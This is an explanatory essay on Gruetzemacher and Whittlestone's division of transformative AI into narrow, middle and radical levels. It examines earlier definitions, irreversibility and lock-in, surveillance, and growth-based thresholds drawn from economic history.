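# Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels of transformative AI

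## Where the idea of transformative AI came from and why the authors divided it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that would change society on a very large scale, whatever abilities it had. The term spread among grant-makers and researchers in AI policy from 2016 onwards, and they soon used it to mean different things. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to clarify it in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (*Futures*, 2022), which divides such AI into three levels by the size of the change it could bring. Narrowly transformative AI could transform mainly one sector, such as warfare. Transformative AI could change most of life and society, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could bring a change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second level has the same name as the whole category, so it is clearer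 to call it "the middle level".

Gruetzemacher studied technology forecasting at Auburn University's business college in Alabama, where he wrote a dissertation called *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Whittlestone worked on the ethics and policy of AI at the University of Cambridge. They wrote mainly for policymakers and strategic planners, who have to prepare for advanced AI before anyone knows what form it will take.

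### Abilities and effects

The term "transformative AI" describes AI's effects on the world, whereas older terms describe what a machine can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence means one that is far better than people at nearly everything, and "high-level machine intelligence", a term common in surveys, means roughly one that can do most human jobs. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* makes the same distinction between capabilities and effects on human well-being.

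Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that terms that classify AI by its abilities are poorly defined and do not necessarily describe what matters most for society.

The poor definitions are evident in a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) describe in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The median estimate for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 45 years. When the question was about AI outperforming humans at all jobs, the median rose to 120 years, although the questions as worded were logically equivalent. Respondents' carelessness may explain some of that gap, but a concept is a poor basis for planning if rewording it shifts the forecast by 75 years.

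AI could fall well short of a human mind and still change society greatly. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Such a system could be useless at most other things. Karnofsky also gave the example of AI that makes it cheap to interpret masses of surveillance data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also allowed for the change to come from many systems, as in Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", where separate systems, each built for its own class of tasks, together do the work that people tend to imagine a single general machine doing.

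Defining AI by its effects has a drawback, though, because effects depend on people as well as machines. The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes this point about military technology in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He writes that the British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first pictured it as a base for planes that would spot for the battleships, while the Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. By the same reasoning, an AI system might transform a country that reorganises itself around the system but barely change a neighbour that doesn't. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reduce the problem by asking about AI's *potential* to bring change, but I doubt any wording could remove it, since someone still has to judge what a society would do with the technology.

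### The definitions they started from

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list four earlier definitions in a table. Overall, they found that writers were using one term for changes of very different sizes.

Karnofsky, writing for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the most demanding definition. Transformative AI is AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky conceded that this left much to judgement and added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, all the work that human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance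 or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky said that neither version strictly implies the other. The clause about jobs and wages is a test of ability and cost. Karnofsky thought that AI which passed it would quite likely bring about the great transition, but regulators, unions and habit could still delay the transition for decades. So even the definition that started the effects-based approach relied on abilities when it had to be made checkable.

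Open Philanthropy later published a note explaining the short version of its definition, because most people who met it without knowing the organisation's work took it to mean something much smaller. Open Philanthropy put this down in part to constant talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that typically refers to a far more modest change. The note also shows that the definition is ambiguous about timing, since it allows a reading on which transformative AI could arrive well before anyone can see the transformation. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact of AI within the next few decades, but it saw a decent chance that developments in those decades would more or less lock that impact in, much as the eventual results of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen.

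Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, quoted Karnofsky's phrase but set a lower threshold, defining transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". In a footnote, Dafoe observed that people applied "transformative" to everything from the "mundane reorganization of industries" to changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, and chose a meaning in between. Dafoe argued that a wider concept keeps researchers in touch with the broader conversation about AI, most of which is not about revolutions, and alert to small beginnings, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Dafoe accepted that it might also draw attention away from the most important impacts.

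That footnote comes close to a three-level scheme, but it only fixes the middle by pointing away from both ends. Elsewhere in the agenda Dafoe wrote of changes comparable to "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution", which is an enormous range. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy. Industrialisation transformed nearly everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would put the two at opposite ends of their scale. (Dafoe commented on drafts of their paper, so this was a friendly disagreement.)

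Horowitz used the term in a different sense. On Horowitz's scale, transformative AI lies between narrow systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and superintelligent general AI. It is perhaps nearer the general end, since it goes beyond a single narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence". Horowitz defines the term by what AI can do and doesn't mention its effects, so AI could meet the definition and change very little. Narrow AI could also change a lot without meeting it, and Horowitz's own article is about how narrow AI might shift the balance of military power. Horowitz's footnote to the term cites a talk by Dafoe from the same year, so the meaning had drifted even between people who were reading each other's work.

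The fourth entry in the table comes from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a survey of 2,000 American adults. Zhang and Dafoe first described AI by the breadth of its effects, saying it could affect "nearly all aspects of society", from the labour market to national security. This description covers how widely the effects might spread but not how large they would be, so it fits a modest change in every sector as well as an upheaval. To ask respondents for a date, they went back to defining AI by ability, and asked about machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. They then asked separately whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity. Even with the ability defined this precisely, respondents disagreed about its effects, with about a third expecting harm on balance and about a quarter expecting benefit.

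For the 2019 expert survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already set a numerical threshold, defining transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in "50% or greater" of economically useful work. They added that people working on AI strategy had not agreed on any threshold. They left the term out of the questionnaire and instead asked attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 when AI systems would be able to complete a given share of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. A share of tasks is not the same as a share of jobs, because AI might manage half of what a lawyer typically does without replacing the lawyer.

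The respondents' forecasts depended heavily on the threshold. The median respondent gave even odds that AI systems could collectively do half of human tasks within 10 years, but for 99% of tasks the median was 50 years. Someone who says "transformative AI" without naming a percentage could be talking about either date.

The 50% definition appears in the table of the paper's first version, from 2019, but not in the final version. It has an obvious gap because it counts only work, which leaves out changes such as a new weapon or a police state with total surveillance that could also transform a society. It also conflates what machines are able to do with whether they have replaced workers, though machines could be able to do a job long before anyone uses them for it.

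### General purpose technologies

These definitions lack a recognisable marker between a reorganised industry and the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found one in economics, the general purpose technology. Such a technology starts with much room for improvement and comes to have wide use, many different uses and many spillovers, meaning benefits beyond the place where someone first applied it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in a 1995 article, where they asked whether such technologies are "engines of growth".

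Electricity is the standard example. Early electric power was expensive and used mainly for lighting. Engineers improved it over decades, and it spread to factory motors, household appliances, radio and eventually computers. The spillovers were at least as important as the power itself. A steam-driven factory had to arrange its machines around a central rotating shaft, but once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could lay out the floor to suit the work. Much of the gain came from redesigning factories in this way, so studying the motor alone would not have revealed it.

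Two of the writers in the table had already put AI in this class. Dafoe called it "a potent general purpose technology", and Horowitz compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, in contrast to a missile, a submarine or a tank. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also used the comparison as a historical yardstick for the middle level. But general purpose technologies do not all lead to change on the same scale. Steam power was one too, and they treat it as an initial driver of the industrial revolution. They left it to later research to explain why steam led to change on a different scale from electricity.

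### From two levels to three

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divided the term partly because they thought discussion of AI clustered around its immediate effects and around human-level or superintelligent machines, while planners neglected the wide range of possibilities in between. The division also lets planners ask whether radically transformative AI might come only after lesser stages that serve as warnings, or might come without them, which is hard to ask when one term covers every level. The two cases would call for quite different preparations.

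Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone began with two main levels, in a version they posted in November 2019 as *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*. They had noticed that some writers used "transformative AI" to mean change like that from electricity, while others meant change like the agricultural or industrial revolution. Still others used the term loosely enough to cover what AI was already doing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore kept "transformative AI" for change on the scale of electricity and coined "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of those revolutions. They compared changes along three dimensions, which they called generality, fundamentality and extremity.

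By the September 2020 version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had added a third level of societal change. In that version they discuss nuclear weapons as a technology that brought transformative change without leading, at least directly, to more broadly transformative technologies. Nuclear weapons don't fit well in a two-level scheme because they were too consequential to leave out but too confined to one domain to be grouped with electricity.

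The October 2021 version keeps the three levels but reduces the dimensions to two, breadth (how many aspects of life a change affects) and extremity (how large the change is for the period in which it happens). Breadth seems to cover most of what "generality" suggests without recalling artificial *general* intelligence, an association best avoided in a scheme about effects. Neither dimension obviously replaces fundamentality.

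Their sense of urgency changed less. In 2020 they called the middle level the most neglected topic in the field, and in 2021 "a particularly neglected topic". In both versions they took seriously the possibility that it would arrive within a decade. In 2021 they added some technologies that might bring it about, including scaled-up language models built on the transformer, the neural network design later used in ChatGPT.

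## How the three levels are defined and told apart

In the final version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three levels by AI's potential to cause practically irreversible change. AI is narrowly transformative if the change would fall mainly within one domain or sector. It reaches the middle level if the change would be "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society". Radically transformative AI meets the middle level's criteria and could also bring "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress and well-being" or reverse social trends previously thought practically irreversible.

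The definitions are easiest to apply as a series of tests. If someone could undo the change, the AI isn't transformative at any level, however many people use it. If the change can't be undone but stays mostly inside one sector, the AI is narrowly transformative. If it reaches most of life, the AI is at least at the middle level, and it is radically transformative if the change is also extreme. All radically transformative AI is therefore also middle-level AI. The narrow level doesn't overlap with the other two, because a change can't be mainly in one sector and also reach most of life.

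Here are the results for five cases. For the historical cases, the last column is the level that an AI technology with similar effects would reach.

| Case | Practically irreversible? | Broad? | Extreme? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | Yes | No | No | None, though the wording of the narrow level fits it |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for now | No | Yes, within warfare | Narrow |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Not enough | Middle |
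| Industrial revolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Radical |
| AI-driven surveillance | Possibly | Only if it entrenches a regime | Possibly | Narrow, but perhaps higher |

### Practically irreversible change

A change is practically irreversible, in the paper's sense, if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available after it happens, even if undoing it is physically possible.

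Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the economist Aviel Verbruggen, who treats reversibility as a matter of degree. His 2013 paper, *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines it as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". The scale runs from flexibility through rigidity and preclusion to absolute irreversibility. Where a change falls depends on how long its impacts last, what it would cost to revoke them, and whether something else could replace what people lost. Whether a substitute will do depends on what people valued. If a company fells an old forest, a plantation can replace the timber, but not the forest for someone who cared about that particular one.

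Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition reduces this scale to pass or fail but gives no threshold for cost or duration. It also doesn't specify who the motivated group is. Many Amish communities in the United States have kept their homes off the electric grid, but they could not shut the grid down for everyone else. Electrification is therefore practically irreversible only if the test is whether a group could undo a change for a whole society, which is presumably what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone meant.

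Changes often become irreversible in this sense through lock-in, the processes that make a choice hard to reverse once people have made it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe, attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines, governance and sometimes small events.

The QWERTY keyboard is the classic example, from a 1985 article by the economic historian Paul David. AcaWiki's *Clio and the economics of QWERTY* summarises David's three-part explanation. The first part is technical interrelatedness, which means that a keyboard is useful only to typists who know its layout, and typists want to learn the layout that employers have. The second is economies of scale, since every new QWERTY typist makes a QWERTY machine a better purchase. The third is that the investment is nearly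 irreversible, because a typist can't transfer years of touch-typing practice to another layout. Railway gauges followed the same pattern. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers favoured a different one. Converting an old line made little sense unless the neighbouring lines converted too, so companies had to pay for coordination as well as the work itself.

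AI could become locked in without being especially capable. If all of a country's hospitals organised their records and staff around one company's mediocre model, replacing it might be as hard as changing the gauge of a railway network.

The narrow definition covers practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, but it sets no minimum size. It therefore doesn't seem to exclude the keyboard's arrangement of letters, which is practically irreversible. Calling that arrangement transformative would be absurd, since another one would have left the world much the same. Readers have to infer a minimum from the paper's comparison with nuclear weapons. Adding the word "major" to the definition would probably fix this.

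Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude algorithmic bias because people can reverse it. A bank that discovers its lending model is turning down qualified applicants from one ethnic group can retrain the model or stop using it. It is reasonable to call the bank's practice reversible, but less reasonable to say the same of the harm to people. Someone who spends three years in prison because of a biased risk score doesn't get those years back, and in Verbruggen's terms the lost years have no substitute. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone can accept that such harms are permanent and still leave them out, since the levels are about change to society. The exclusion would look weaker if courts and agencies across a country had built their procedures around the same score, because the bias itself might then become locked in.

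### Breadth and the missing combination

The change nuclear weapons made to world politics may be easier to reverse than it seems. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. He argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as a state "unmakes" this system, which includes letting the tacit knowledge of how to build the weapons fade. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990. But no group today could make every nuclear power do the same, so the change counts as irreversible for now.

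Nuclear weapons are not broad enough in their effects to qualify, since work, schooling and family life would probably be much the same without them, whereas electricity changed all three. "Most important aspects" seems to mean a majority of the important aspects, so a technology could leave a few unchanged and still qualify.

The paper's two dimensions, breadth and extremity, give four combinations, but it defines only three levels. Change is narrow and moderate at the narrow level, broad and moderate at the middle level, and broad and extreme at the radical level. The paper has no level for change that is narrow and extreme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone address this gap in a footnote, saying that breadth and extremity usually vary together.

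That may be true in general, but their own example of a narrow change doesn't fit it well. Within a few years of the first serious attempts to build an atomic bomb, a single one could destroy a city, which would otherwise have taken a raid by hundreds of bombers. It's hard to think of a more extreme change in warfare. Extremity could instead mean the size of a change to society as a whole, in which case a change to one sector could never be very extreme. But then extremity would partly measure breadth, and the two dimensions would no longer be separate.

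Planners could be misled if they read the levels as a ranking of how much to worry about a technology. Suppose AI enabled one navy to track every other country's submarines. Most of life would go on as before, so the technology would be narrowly transformative at best, but it would threaten the weapons that several countries rely on to deter a nuclear attack. A government could reasonably worry more about that than about a middle-level technology that arrived slowly and mostly made people richer.

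### Extreme enough to change the measures of progress

The industrial revolution passes all three tests. Income per person had barely risen for most of history, then began to rise and kept rising. Electricity also made people richer, but over decades and in economies that were already growing.

The phrase "radical changes to the metrics" is not entirely clear. It could mean that familiar measures such as income and life expectancy change more than they ever have, or that people need new measures because the old ones are no longer useful. The industrial revolution clearly qualifies on the first reading but is a weaker case on the second, since historians compare incomes and lifespans before and after it. Similarly, AI that made everyone ten times richer might qualify on the first reading but not the second. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers,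 summarises the highest level as "redefining metrics of human progress", which seems to follow the second reading.

Speed also makes the levels hard to tell apart. If AI had all of electricity's effects in five years instead of fifty, the change would count as more extreme, because extremity depends partly on how long a change takes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI might well match electricity in much less time, and that this could leave workers too little time to move into new jobs. But they also thought such a rapid change might still fall short of the radical level. These views are consistent only if the level depends on what happens to the measures of progress, with speed as one contributing factor. They don't specify how much faster than electricity a change would have to be to count as radical.

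AI can also reach the radical level by reversing a trend thought practically irreversible. This is consistent if "irreversible" means that nobody could undo the trend with the knowledge and resources they had before AI supplied new ones. Without that qualification, any trend that AI reversed would have been reversible all along. Verbruggen's costs of revoking an action also vary with time.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of colonialism, whose effects arguably became locked in for many nations. Economic equality between countries may have seemed virtually impossible until recently. They suggest that radically transformative AI might erase or strengthen those inequalities.

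The drawback of this solution is that any judgment that a change is irreversible becomes provisional. A technology that counts as transformative today might stop counting once someone invents a way to undo its effects. The clause also depends on what people had "previously thought", so more trends would qualify if people had been pessimistic about changing them. A trend that experts had wrongly judged permanent would qualify just as well as one that nobody could have changed.

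### The case of surveillance

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place AI-driven surveillance at the narrow level, but concede that lasting authoritarianism would go beyond it. The case is hard to classify because the technology could affect who is able to undo it. If a government used AI to read every message and identify organisers before they could meet, it would prevent any group motivated to end the surveillance from forming. The change might then be practically irreversible, even though the cameras and software would be easy to switch off.

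The breadth of the change depends on what the government does with this power. If it only catches more burglars, the change is limited to policing. But a government that stays in power for generations can determine what schools teach, what newspapers print and who gets a job, and so change most of life. A regime that ended a long spread of democracy might even satisfy the radical level's clause about reversing trends.

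Other writers have separate names for the worst outcomes. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, includes definitions of "stable totalitarianism", in which a small group uses AI to subjugate the rest of the world for a long time, and "value lock-in", in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. Maas classes both among the critical capabilities of AI systems rather than among AI's overall effects on society. Either would seem to belong well above the narrow level on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. So the same cameras and software could belong at any of the three levels, depending on the politics of the country that installs them.

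### Judging potential before deployment

The 2019 definitions covered AI that would "lead to" a given change, while the final ones cover AI with the *potential* to do so. This allows planners to classify a technology before it has had its effects, and a danger still counts if good policy later averts it. But the definitions don't specify how likely the change must be, so they cover AI with a one-in-a-million chance of remaking society as well as AI with an even chance.

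Nuclear weapons belong at the radical level if judged by their potential, because a full-scale nuclear war would have affected nearly every aspect of life and could have reversed centuries of rising living standards. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's comparison works only if one judges nuclear weapons by what they have done so far, whereas for AI the definitions require a judgement about what it might do. A forecaster could fix this inconsistency by stating a probability and a period, such as a 10% chance of middle-level change within 20 years of release, although any such figures would be somewhat arbitrary.

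Even if a definition states a probability, someone has to estimate it in advance. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI covers 101 definitions of 69 terms, including the middle and radical levels but not the narrow one. Maas sorts the definitions by whether they describe the form of advanced AI, the route to building it, its effects on society or its critical capabilities. Terms based on effects suit researchers who study AI's place in society, and make it easier to learn from historical precedents. They suit regulators less well because, as Maas warns, transformative systems may be identifiable only in retrospect, once they have spread through the economy. One criterion Maas discusses for a good regulatory definition is "ex ante clarity", meaning that a regulator could tell whether a model falls under the definition before anyone deploys it, and ideally before anyone builds it.

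Definitions that are easy to check in advance can stop covering what officials care about, and the same review gives examples. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. A term based on effects is less likely to have this problem, but a regulator may not be able to apply it in time.

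This objection would defeat a legal definition, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels are for planners, who can use a rough judgement about what a technology might do and revise it later. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes a way to make such judgements earlier. Experts identify milestones on the way to transformative progress and map how one leads to another, and some of these milestones can then serve as early warnings. Many are likely to be things that AI can do, so abilities still count as evidence even though they are no longer part of the definition.

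### How later writers changed the definitions

In a report, the Centre for Future Generations reduces the three levels to AI that influences one economic sector, AI that influences all sectors and AI that redefines the measures of progress. This makes the middle level stricter in one way, because it requires influence on "all sectors" rather than "most important aspects of life", but narrower in another, because it covers only the economy. The Centre finds the literature unclear and then adopts Dafoe's looser definition.

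Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, stayed closer to the paper's wording in a 2024 post. The group quoted the definition of the middle level and then offered its own: "AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The word "significant" sets a minimum size for the changes, which the narrow level lacks. But the group also used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as "loose benchmarks", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place those at the radical level. Electricity arguably fits the group's definition but falls short of its benchmarks.

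The group's examples are just as mixed, and include mass unemployment after AI automates a large fraction of current tasks and a virus that kills nearly all humans. A single milestone may be enough for a group that wants to prepare for any very large change within a few years. It is less useful for forecasting, because AI's equivalent of electricity could arrive decades before its equivalent of the industrial revolution.

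Convergence Analysis also replaced "potential" with "causes", which fits poorly with the group's own view of timing. It stresses that transformative AI will be developed before it transforms society, since people need time to adopt it. But if AI must cause the change to count as transformative, nobody can be sure that a new system qualifies on the day it is released. Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's wording, it could qualify that day even if society took 20 years to change.

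## The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hold that the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which they call "production revolutions", changed human life on a larger scale than electricity or computers did. Their division between the middle and radical levels depends on this difference.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start from the work of Robert Ayres, who counted five technological transformations since 1770. In the first, from 1770 to 1800, large-scale use of coal replaced water power. In the second, from 1825 to 1850, steam power came into textile mills and railways. The third, from 1860 to 1900, brought steel, electric light, telephones and motors. The fourth, from 1930 to 1950, brought synthetic materials and electronics. In the fifth, since 1980, computers and telecommunications have converged. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone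 list general purpose technologies alongside each transformation, such as steam power for the first and electricity for the third.

Ayres treated the first two transformations together as the industrial revolution, which makes it bigger than anything else on the list. To argue that it was also a different kind of event, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who described it as a "phase transition", a term from physics for an abrupt change in behaviour, as when steadily heated water boils. Better technology had mostly fed more people at about the same standard of living before the industrial revolution, but afterwards it made the average person richer.

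AI's place on such a list is open to dispute. The economist Carlota Perez, who has a slightly different list of five, warns that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution". She expects AI to eliminate some industries and create others, but sees it as part of the computing revolution, which is still spreading. On that view, even very disruptive AI would extend Ayres's fifth transformation rather than begin a sixth.

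### World output since the Stone Age

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone support their claim with a graph of two measures since 2000 BCE, world GDP and war-making capacity. The GDP figures come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). They imply that world output grew about 58-fold between 2000 BCE and 1800, and about 59-fold in the next 200 years.

Doubling times make the change of pace easier to see. If output grows at a rate *r* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years. Growth of 0.1% a year doubles output in about 690 years, 3% in about 23 years and 30% in less than 3. Applied to De Long's estimates, the formula gives these results:

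| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BCE | 0.001% | 57,000 years |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.007% | 11,000 years |
| 5000–2000 BCE | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 2000 BCE–1 CE | 0.09% | 760 years |
| 1–1500 | 0.08% | 900 years |
| 1500–1750 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1750–1850 | 0.7% | 100 years |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 45 years |
| 1900–2000 | 3% | 24 years |

The older rows deserve little trust. De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person, but had no income figures from before 1820. He noticed that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, population grew faster when incomes were higher, and assumed that the same had been true earlier. He therefore inferred low incomes from slow population growth in the distant past. In Equitable Growth's reprint of *Estimates of World GDP* (2014), De Long calls this making data up "out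 of thin air".

The population figures are no more reliable. De Long took them from the economist Michael Kremer, and *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces Kremer's estimates for the period between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The first 1,600 years of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's GDP line therefore seem to rest on that paragraph. The current Our World in Data series has no estimates from before 1 CE.

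De Long's preferred series also adjusts for new goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth since then by an extra factor of four. World output since the year 1 rises about 2,200-fold in that series, compared with 560-fold in the unadjusted series used in the table.

But no plausible correction would remove the contrast between ancient and modern growth. If output had grown by even 1% a year from the year 1 to 1750, it would have increased by a factor of about 36 million.

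The second measure, military power, is weaker evidence. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, scored the most developed parts of the West and the East, with the West in 2000 set at 250 points. The West gets 0.01 points for 2000 BCE, 0.5 for 1800 and 5 for 1900. Morris called the 1900 score "no more than a guesstimate" and thought a score half as large was about as plausible. Destructive power is also an odd measure of human progress. The West's score rose tenfold in the 19th century and fiftyfold in the 20th, so its biggest jump came a century too late to be a direct sign of the industrial revolution. That jump was partly due to nuclear weapons, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place at the narrow level.

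### Turning the comparison into a threshold

Several writers have tried to quantify the growth a new industrial revolution would involve. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that world growth had risen about tenfold, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to 1% after 1850. By analogy, transformative AI would raise growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the same organisation set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes explosive growth as a roughly tenfold acceleration.

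Economists have since proposed a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, require AI to raise the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. If it normally grew by 1% a year, AI would have to raise that to at least 3–5%. Such growth would be remarkable but far below Cotra's threshold.

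*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models a new industrial revolution as growth about 2.3 times faster than before, an average over three industrial revolutions, including the digital one. Growth in world income per person rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year with the second revolution and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the third. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would reject this method, since they rank computers and electricity below the original industrial revolution. Forecasters could describe either a 2.3-fold or a tenfold acceleration as a new industrial revolution, but starting from 3% growth, the first would double output in about 10 years and the second in less than 3.

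Even the word "extreme" is a poor guide to how much growth a scenario involves. In the "extreme change" scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, which is about what growth at Davidson's threshold would add in a single year.

None of the thresholds above is very informative unless it also states how long the growth has to last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions such as the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until most people have them, from technologies with longer-lived effects. If AI produced 30% growth for one year and growth then returned to normal, people would be 30% richer, a much smaller gain than the industrial revolution produced.

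A growth threshold could also miss the most important change. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. No growth threshold would identify such AI in advance, but it would certainly be radically transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) avoids growth rates and defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people. This definition is easier to check than a future growth rate, but it is based on ability, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to move away from.

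### Does the agricultural revolution qualify?

The agricultural revolution doesn't appear in the graph. By 2000 BCE, people in the Middle East and China had been farming for thousands of years. Morris's scores couldn't have shown it anyway, because they are zero before 3000 BCE.

De Long's longer series covers the agricultural revolution. World population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 27 million in 2000 BCE, and output grew about eightfold. The growth rate rose from 0.001% a year before farming to 0.06% once farming had spread. But at 0.06% a year, output grows by less than 2% in a 30-year generation, so nobody alive at the time could have noticed the acceleration.

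It is also unclear whether people's lives improved. De Long cites studies of skeletons in which men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches (160 cm), compared with 69 inches (175 cm) for men shortly before agriculture. Farmers' bones and teeth also show more signs of malnutrition and infectious disease. But De Long's own income estimates rise by about a fifth between 10,000 and 2000 BCE, only because his method treats faster population growth as a sign of higher income. The skeletons are better evidence because they come from the people in question.

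The agricultural revolution is an awkward model for the scheme's radical level. Extremity depends partly on how long a change takes, and the shift to farming took millennia, so in absolute terms it was much less extreme than electrification. It qualifies more easily when compared with the pace of change before it, because growth became about 50 times faster. By that standard, though, AI would have to speed up an economy that already doubles every few decades, which is much harder than matching the speed of the agricultural revolution.

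The 2019 version of the paper handled this case better. It included a separate dimension, fundamentality, which measured how far a change affects the basic ways people live, work and organise. It suggested that the agricultural revolution was perhaps the most fundamental change in history, and used the industrial revolution as its example of extremity. When Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone dropped fundamentality, they lost the best reason for grouping the two revolutions together.

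Falling health doesn't disqualify farming, because the radical level requires radical changes to the measures of progress and well-being, which can include large declines. But it does make the comparison less reassuring. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) restates Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and adds that the transition would be much faster than the earlier ones. If AI made most people worse off for a while, as farming apparently did, the harm might not last as long, but people would have less time to adapt.

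### Separate phases or one long acceleration

The radical level marks a real boundary in history if growth has jumped from one phase to another. But growth may instead have accelerated smoothly for 10,000 years, in which case the industrial revolution is just a steep part of the curve, and any line between it and electricity is partly arbitrary.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, takes the first view. Using a modified version of De Long's series, Hanson found that a combination of hunting, farming and industry modes, each with its own steady growth rate, described the history of world output reasonably well.

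David Roodman explored the smooth alternative in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. The mechanism behind it is a feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In a reply posted under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman gives the equation as roughly

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *g* is the growth rate, *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, the growth rate never changes. If *B* is 1, it rises in proportion to the economy, as Kremer proposed. Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. At that value each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling took 24 years, all the later ones together would take only about 52, and output would then be infinite. That can't literally happen, and Roodman took the result as a sign that such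 a system is unstable and could end in collapse as well as explosion.

Garfinkel found that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend of smooth acceleration. A one-off transition fitted the data at least as well. The estimates in the table above show slightly slower growth between 1 and 1500 than in the previous 2,000 years, which a smooth curve wouldn't predict. But the growth rate roughly quadrupled between 1500 and 1750, before steam power could have had much effect, which makes a sudden industrial phase look doubtful too.

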